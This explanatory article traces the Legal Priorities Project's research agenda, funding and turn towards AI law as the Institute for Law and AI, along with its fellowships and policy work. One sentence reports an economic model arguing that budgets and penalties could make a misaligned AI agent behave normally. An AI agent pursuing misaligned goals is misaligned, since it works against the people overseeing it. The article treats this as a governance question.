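Section 6, on institutional design, covers topics from world governance to constitutions flexible enough to cope with change. Several of its questions are about sentience, the capacity to have experiences such as pain. Lawyers traditionally divide the world into persons, who can have rights, and things, which cannot. One question is whether this division can protect every sentient being, and another is whether a "Universal Declaration of Sentient Rights" is feasible.

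Other questions are closer to the daily work of government, such as how officials should weigh the risks and benefits of a new technology. In 2022 the Legal Priorities Project ran a writing competition on how cost-benefit analysis could account for existential and catastrophic risks, with prizes of up to $30,000. The judges included a retired branch chief from the White House office that reviews federal regulations.

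The meta-research in Section 7 is about where legal work has the most effect, including whether scholars should focus on national or international law and whether they should try to influence judges or officials. Winter told Hear This Idea that LPP might concentrate on courts, because most other people working on the long-term future were already addressing legislators and because courts in liberal democracies protect groups who lose elections. Winter was unsure about this, and it was also unclear whether lawsuits would achieve anything that technical work on AI safety could not.

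### Space, animals and the return of climate change

The agenda treats space governance and animal law separately because its authors could not yet compare them precisely with the main areas. Effective Thesis' *Space governance*, a guide for students choosing a thesis topic, reproduces two of the agenda's questions on space. The first is who should own resources mined there. Mining could severely harm the economies of developing countries that export the same materials, so the agenda also covers how to share the benefits. The second is how to prevent an arms race in space, which current treaties do not adequately rule out. Possible solutions include codes of conduct and bans on particular weapons.

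Effective Thesis acknowledges that it may be too early for research to affect how people eventually govern settlements in space. This is a serious doubt about tractability, but it applies much less to space weapons and mining, which governments and companies may have to deal with fairly soon.

The agenda argues that animal lawyers and longtermists have wrongly ignored each other's concerns, with very few animal lawyers thinking about the far future and very few longtermists thinking about other species. Its questions include whether conservation laws such as the US Endangered Species Act, which protect populations, could also protect the welfare of individual animals. The authors are very uncertain whether gradual or fundamental legal change would help animals more, and expect the best approach to combine them. The agenda also discusses animals in other sections, such as the one on biology,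 which criticises pandemic planning for overlooking animal welfare.

When the Legal Priorities Project (LPP) introduced itself in 2020, extreme climate risk was one of its four focus areas. The agenda that followed a few months later had no section on it, and meta-research had become the fourth main area. LPP had also considered nuclear security but thought it might be less neglected than other problems. In 2022, LPP listed a new chapter of the agenda, *Extreme climate change*, by Daniel Bertram.

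### What legal academics think the law can do

Martínez and Winter surveyed legal academics for *Protecting future generations: A global survey of legal academics*. Winter told Hear This Idea that respondents rated how much their legal system protects various groups and how much it ideally should. The survey distinguished between people living within the next 25 years, 25 to 100 years from now, and more than 100 years from now.

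The academics surveyed thought that people living more than a century from now, the most distant group, receive about a third of the protection they should have. This gap was larger than for any other group in the survey, including animals and people in other countries. The desired level of protection for the most distant group was roughly what people alive today already get. The academics would still protect people less the further in the future they live, so their answers support a large change in the law but not equal treatment of all generations.

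The survey also asked how well different areas of law could protect future people. Constitutional and environmental law were rated highest, and climate change scored highly among the problems that law might help with. Winter thought this made sense because people know much more about how to limit climate change than about how to align AI. By this measure, LPP had left out one of the problems that legal academics considered most tractable. That might still have been the right choice, because thousands of people already work on climate change and one more may add little.

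However, the ratings are questionable because environmental law scored higher than law as a whole, which includes it. Martínez and Winter suspect a link to the conjunction fallacy, the common mistake of judging a specific description to be more probable than a general one that includes it. Respondents may instead have thought of concrete successes when they read "environmental law" but averaged over every field, including tax and divorce, when they read "law".

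In either case, the scores may partly measure how easily a lawyer can think of an example, which would favour climate change over AI, since AI had produced few cases by 2021. They are not estimates of what the law can do. The answers about how much protection people should have are less affected by how easily examples come to mind, because they express values rather than predictions.

### Constitutions on paper and in practice

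*The rise of the constitutional protection of future generations*, by Renan Araújo and Leonie Koessler, found that 81 of 196 constitutions (41%) mention future generations. But many of these provisions may have little effect. The constitutions of Nigeria and South Sudan each provide for a fund for future generations, but neither country ever created it.

According to Winter, the strongest protection in practice comes from provisions that grew out of environmental rights, as in Germany and Brazil. He thought lawyers should argue that existing fundamental rights apply regardless of when a person lives, but stressed that this was only his best guess. A possible reason is that people alive today can go to court over a right they share with their descendants, whereas no particular person loses anything when a government fails to set up a fund.

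Drafters also have to choose between broad and precise wording. Winter thought precise rules might work better in the near term, but that judges could extend broad ones as society comes to care about more kinds of beings. Either kind of rule applies only while the constitution remains in force, and the average constitution lasts only 16 years.

### Disagreements in the 2022 symposium

In June 2022, the Legal Priorities Project (LPP) and Amal Sethi of the University of Hamburg held a conference with 30 participants, which LPP called the first on longtermism and the law. Verfassungsblog, an academic forum on constitutional law, then published some of the contributions as a symposium. LPP counted five of them among its own output, so most of the disagreement was between people who broadly shared its concerns.

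One disagreement was about how much legal rules can accomplish. Christoph Bublitz and Winter proposed a new decision rule, "in dubio pro futura" ("when in doubt, for the future"), to preserve humanity's long-term interests. Ernst-Ulrich Petersmann, writing about the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, put more weight on politics, arguing that a rules-based order depends on a constant struggle against abuses of power. Petersmann called for a "Sisyphus morality", after the figure in Greek myth who must push a boulder uphill forever. The funds that were never built in Nigeria and South Sudan support Petersmann's view, since both countries had the rule but nobody made the government follow it.

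A piece on EU competition law reached a more optimistic conclusion about existing rules. It found that regulators could still enforce the law effectively in many of the possible futures it considered, although they might find it harder to detect and remedy violations. In other futures, the law could become much less effective.

Contributors also debated whether to include animals. The case for putting people first is that humanity has to survive and flourish before it can do much for anyone else in the long run. Andrew Stawasz and Jeff Sebo, who helped write the agenda, accepted on Verfassungsblog that human potential matters for this reason, but they wanted lawyers to give animals more consideration now. They argued that early moral and legal choices limit later ones.

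Whether they are right depends largely on what would happen without such work. Lawyers lose little by waiting if people will gradually come to care about animals anyway, as Winter thought historical trends suggested, but if today's laws could become permanent, waiting might mean that animals never get protection.

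## From the Legal Priorities Project to the Institute for Law and AI

The idea for the Legal Priorities Project (LPP) came from an effective altruism group at Harvard Law School in autumn 2018. Later accounts differ on when the organisation began. In its report on 2022, LPP dated its inception to late 2019. According to LawAI's current "About" page, *Practical legal analysis for AI policy*, Winter and Martínez met and launched the project at Harvard Law School in 2019, with help from O'Keefe and Schuett (now Jonas Freund). The EA Forum wiki entry *Institute for Law and AI* gives 2020 as the founding year.

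The dates probably refer to different steps, from the first conversations to the public launch. Schuett announced the project on the EA Forum on 30 August 2020. By then LPP had held a seminar at Harvard Law School, run its first summer research fellowship and raised two rounds of funding from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. Its founders were considering setting up a centre at a leading law school within two years, but LPP stayed independent.

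### Funding

American nonprofits report their finances to the tax authorities every year, and ProPublica's *Legal Priorities Inc* reproduces the figures from LPP's filings.

| Year | Revenue ($ million) | Expenses ($ million) | Net assets at year end ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 2021 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| 2022 | 1.46 | 1.14 | 0.73 |
| 2023 | 0.96 | 1.12 | 0.23 |
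| 2024 | 7.85 | 2.06 | 6.02 |

LPP began with very little money, and Winter took no pay as its president in 2020 or 2021. By July 2022, according to the EA Forum entry, it had received nearly $1.2 million from the Future Fund, which gave away money from Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business. If the fund paid all of that in 2022, it supplied about four-fifths of LPP's revenue that year. Two smaller funders also contributed. Effective Altruism Funds gave LPP more than $130,000, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about twice as much, more than $260,000.

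Bankman-Fried's business collapsed that November. LPP wrote in its annual report that some large donors in effective altruism had cut back and that it wanted to rely on more than a handful of donors, though this was hard for anyone working on neglected topics. It spent more than it raised in 2023 and ended the year with enough money for about ten weeks of spending at that rate.

Revenue then rose eightfold in 2024. Nonprofits often record a multi-year grant in full in the year the donor commits it, so the jump may overstate how much more LPP could spend each year.

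Open Philanthropy also recommended $75,000 for LPP's Summer Research Fellowship in Law & AI. The agenda had cited this same funder in support of giving AI priority.

### Why it turned to AI

The Legal Priorities Project (LPP) at first considered AI as serious as engineered pandemics but harder for lawyers to influence. In its report on 2022, published in May 2023, LPP announced that AI would become more central to its research. It said that it revised its priorities based on the results of its own activities, changes in the outside world, and the findings of other priorities researchers.

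Researchers had come to expect transformative AI much sooner than before. ChatGPT, Microsoft's Bing chatbot and GPT-4 had made legal academics and policymakers take the subject seriously. Researchers had also begun to agree on measures that would probably help, such as safety tests and controls on computing power, so lawyers had something specific to work on. But LPP worried that the new attention might lead governments that recognised AI's power but ignored alignment to adopt harmful policies that were hard to reverse.

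LPP's original subject had meanwhile become less promising, partly because academics and policymakers were less receptive to openly longtermist work after Bankman-Fried's fall. LPP also believed it had done much to show that legal protection for future generations is common sense, so more research on it would bring diminishing returns. This does not mean that the law gave future generations as much protection as the legal academics in LPP's survey wanted.

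Under the new priorities, LPP moved towards US law, because an American company was most likely to build transformative AI if it came soon. It planned more reports for policymakers, who could not wait for academic journals, and fewer surveys of law professors. It also decided not to start major new projects on the general protection of future generations. LPP admitted that two and a half years earlier, around the time it was writing the agenda, it had not foreseen the focus on shorter timelines.

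It also proposed a new way to compare laws, the "Most Important Case Hypothesis", which says that most of a law's net effect may depend on how well it handles a few extremely important situations, rather than on how well it works on average. Suppose one law does 1 unit of good in each of 10,000 ordinary cases, 10,000 in total. Another does nothing in ordinary cases but reduces the chance of a catastrophe that would do 10 million units of harm by half a percentage point. That reduction is worth 50,000 units, five times as much. If the reduction were only a tenth of a percentage point, the two laws would be equally good.

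The hypothesis simplifies the comparison but makes it depend entirely on a very small probability that is hard to estimate. LPP hoped forecasters could help estimate it. It also planned experiments in which real judges would decide the same cases about catastrophic risk under different laws, to find out which wording led them to act. It acknowledged that the hypothesis might fail.

LawAI's "About" page gives a shorter explanation. After exploring problems from pandemic preparedness to institutional design, its founders became convinced that AI was "the highest-priority legal challenge of our time" and saw a clear gap in rigorous legal research on it. These reasons match the agenda's criteria of importance and neglectedness. The page does not mention the hostility towards longtermism. LawAI's stated mission is now to promote "security, welfare, and the rule of law", whereas LPP's was to reduce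 existential risk and help future generations flourish.

LPP counted the surge of interest in AI as a reason to work on it, because the surge created openings for legal change. But the surge also made AI less neglected, which counts against prioritizing it under the agenda's own method. The two points can be reconciled if the new interest came mostly from people without legal training, or from lawyers who ignored the most serious risks. That was plausible in early 2023, but it needs rechecking as more lawyers enter the field.

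### The new name and the missing update

The new name came into use between late November 2023 and April 2024. When Maas posted three reports on AI governance to the Effective Altruism Forum on 28 November 2023, the link still led to LPP's old website. His slides for a talk on 27 April 2024, *Crafting International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Maas, 2024), include an email address at law-ai.org, the new site. The November reports now carry the new name too, but LawAI could have added it later. The organisation's legal name was still Legal Priorities Inc in its tax filing for 2024.

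An updated agenda does not seem to have appeared. LPP tried to finish one before its summer institute in September 2022, postponed it repeatedly, and then promised it for 2023. The Institute for Law and AI lists several literature reviews among its autumn 2023 publications, but no agenda. Its list goes back only to March 2021, so the original agenda is missing too.

Two later documents serve part of the agenda's purpose for AI. *Advanced AI governance* (Maas, 2023) reviews existing research on the problems AI poses, the options for governing it and specific policy proposals. The review shows newcomers what others have already studied, which the agenda's lists of questions mostly did not. LawAI has also published a list of "future frontiers", which are topics it might work on and encourages others to take up now. They include regulating AI that governments develop themselves, regulating systems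 that companies use internally before release, and closing legal loopholes quickly. Nothing similar has replaced the agenda's chapters on biology, space or animals.

### What LawAI does now

LPP had the equivalent of 6.1 full-time core staff in 2022, of whom 3.6 were researchers, and spent about $1.1 million. LawAI's *Annual Report 2025* describes growth from 20 to 28 staff during the year and expenses of $5.1 million. The 2025 staff figures count people rather than full-time equivalents, so they are not quite comparable with those for 2022. LawAI expects to grow by half in each of the next two years.

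The US Law and Policy team studies regulators' powers, the use of computing power as a basis for regulation, and liability and insurance. In 2025 Congress considered a moratorium on state AI laws as part of a large budget bill. The team argued that the proposal raised problems under the Byrd Rule, which keeps provisions unrelated to the budget out of such bills in the Senate, and it briefed congressional staff. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. Many other groups had opposed it, so the vote is weak evidence of how much LawAI's advice mattered. The team also sent comments to a California working group on advanced AI and was satisfied with the final report.

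The EU Law team focuses on general-purpose AI models and is working with the University of Cambridge on a detailed commentary on the relevant parts of the AI Act. Winter advised the European AI Office on the safety and security chapter of its code of practice for these models, which came out in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Winter's advice is probably the closest anyone from LPP has come to shaping the text of a major set of AI rules, though LawAI does not identify which passages, if any, it changed.

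The Legal Frontiers team, which developed law-following AI, works on ideas that governments may need later. In December 2025 it published an article on AI agents that follow treaties. A government might promise to use only agents designed to obey a particular treaty, to make its commitment more credible to other countries. The agenda had asked how effective treaties on AI could be, and this proposal would use AI to strengthen treaties. Other countries would still need a way to check which agents the government was really using.

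LawAI's theme for 2026 is "radical optionality", its answer to the agenda's question of when to regulate. Under this approach, lawmakers would give governments the information, staff and legal powers to act quickly once the risks are clearer, instead of choosing between acting early and waiting. One LawAI report, for example, describes how the US government could bring in technical experts during a national security crisis involving AI.

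The approach should appeal to people who disagree about how dangerous AI is, since better-informed officials are useful either way. It has two weaknesses. Governments can abuse powers they acquire for emergencies, which was one of the concerns raised in the agenda. The ability to act quickly is also useful only if someone recognises in time that action is needed.

### Training lawyers for AI governance

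LPP had trouble finding experienced people. In early 2022 it advertised four senior researcher positions, received 79 applications and hired only Maas. It wrote that most applicants were highly qualified but new to its priorities, which gave it a practical reason to train people itself.

The main routes were research fellowships, a one-week summer institute, conferences and a writing competition. The fellowship suited researchers who already knew the subject, and it led to some further work. Amal Sethi, a fellow in 2021, helped organise the 2022 conference on longtermism and the law. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, another 2021 fellow, won first prize in the writing competition for a paper inspired by the fellowship. LPP awarded prizes to six papers but thought the competition might have less effect than it had hoped, because of timing and coordination problems. It also concluded that the conference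 had probably covered too many topics.

LPP designed the summer institute for people with less background. The 2022 institute in Oxford attracted 473 applicants, of whom 402 (85%) had little or no previous exposure to longtermism. LPP admitted 35 people from 18 countries, but only 14 of them (40%) were newcomers to longtermism. It accepted about 3% of the newcomers who applied and about 30% of everyone else. People who already knew the ideas may have written better applications.

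When LPP asked participants how likely they were to recommend it, their average answer was 9.1 out of 10. Four months later, LPP asked them what good had come of it and published some of the answers. One participant had started a working group on law and AI, another had begun a fellowship at LPP, and another had joined a project on biological policy. One had turned down a job at a corporate law firm and was looking for policy work instead.

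LawAI now runs these programmes on a much larger scale, and all of them are about AI. In 2025 it held its summer institute in Virginia, a forum on EU law in Cambridge and a workshop on law-following AI, which together drew more than 200 participants. Its summer research fellowship is paid and has tracks for US law, EU law and Legal Frontiers.

LawAI reported 6,089 applications for its seasonal fellowships in 2025, up from 638 in 2024. It also reported 4,971 applications for the summer fellowship alone, a 6.8-fold increase. That would mean about 730 summer applications in 2024, more than the reported total for all seasonal fellowships that year. Both 2024 figures cannot be right unless LawAI counted applications in different ways, but applications clearly rose by a very large amount.

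Two of LawAI's former research scholars began working at the European AI Office in 2025, and two more scholars and a former summer fellow accepted posts there for 2026. Other alumni have gone to the UK's AI Security Institute, AI companies, think tanks and universities. Henry Thompson, a fellow who is now an assistant professor of economics, used a simple model to argue that budgets and government penalties could make even a misaligned AI agent behave normally. If that is right, legal rules could partly compensate for failures in technical alignment.

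### How much the programmes changed

These results are encouraging but weak evidence that the programmes changed anyone's career. LPP selected 35 people from 473, and people who win such places often find good jobs anyway. The participant who turned down the law firm may already have had doubts about it. LPP also relied on participants to report their own progress and published only some of what they wrote.

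LPP could have roughly estimated the institute's effect by using rejected applicants as a comparison group. It turned down 438 applicants in 2022, and some of them must have been almost as strong as the people it admitted. It could have asked both groups about their work two years later and compared the answers. LawAI has since advertised a job whose duties include analysing the impact of its programmes.

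Even a large effect would not show that the agenda itself had worked, because the fellowships offered money, advice and contacts, and interest in AI law grew everywhere after ChatGPT. The first fellowship also predated the agenda. The agenda may have helped LPP attract donors and staff, but nobody has measured whether it did.

The career outcomes support the narrower conclusion that LPP began training lawyers for legal work on advanced AI before most law schools or governments saw a need for it. The European AI Office needed lawyers with this expertise, and LawAI had several.

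### Traces of the agenda itself

A few organisations outside LPP have used or recommended the agenda directly. In November 2023 the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, held two webinars on AI and biosecurity. Their briefing packet, *Charting a Responsible Future in AI and Biosecurity* (2023), reprints the agenda's introduction and its chapters on AI and biology. The only other item under "Legal Considerations" is an article by Schuett on how to define the systems that AI rules should cover. The whole legal section thus came from LPP's circle, which suggests that little else was available on the subject, as the agenda had argued. But the packet doesn't show that the participants read the chapters or that any policy changed.

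The Unjournal put the agenda first on a list of resources likely to lead to important legal scholarship. The list appeared in *Legal scholarship*, its December 2024 proposal to start evaluating legal papers. The proposal's main argument was that leading American law journals have little expert review. Students with about two years of legal training choose most of the articles. An author can submit to 50 or 100 journals at once, then use an offer from a lesser journal to get the attention of a better one.

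The Unjournal would instead pay legal scholars about $450 to publicly assess a paper. Its example was a 2024 article in which Gabriel Weil, now a senior fellow at LawAI, argues that courts should treat some AI development as "abnormally dangerous", a category with stricter liability. One evaluator could check whether the legal category fits, and another could check whether the claims about AI's dangers are accurate.

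The proposal recognised several difficulties. Legal arguments are harder to test against data than economic ones, and scholars who disagree about how to read a constitution may also disagree about whether a paper is good. Each evaluation might take six months, which could be too slow for AI policy. Professors are used to letting students select papers, and one told The Unjournal that they would first have to believe anyone cared about the results.

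By June 2026 The Unjournal had not started a pilot because it still lacked the established legal scholar it wanted as a co-leader. Reinstein and The Unjournal thought that finding one who would work for modest pay would be enough to begin.
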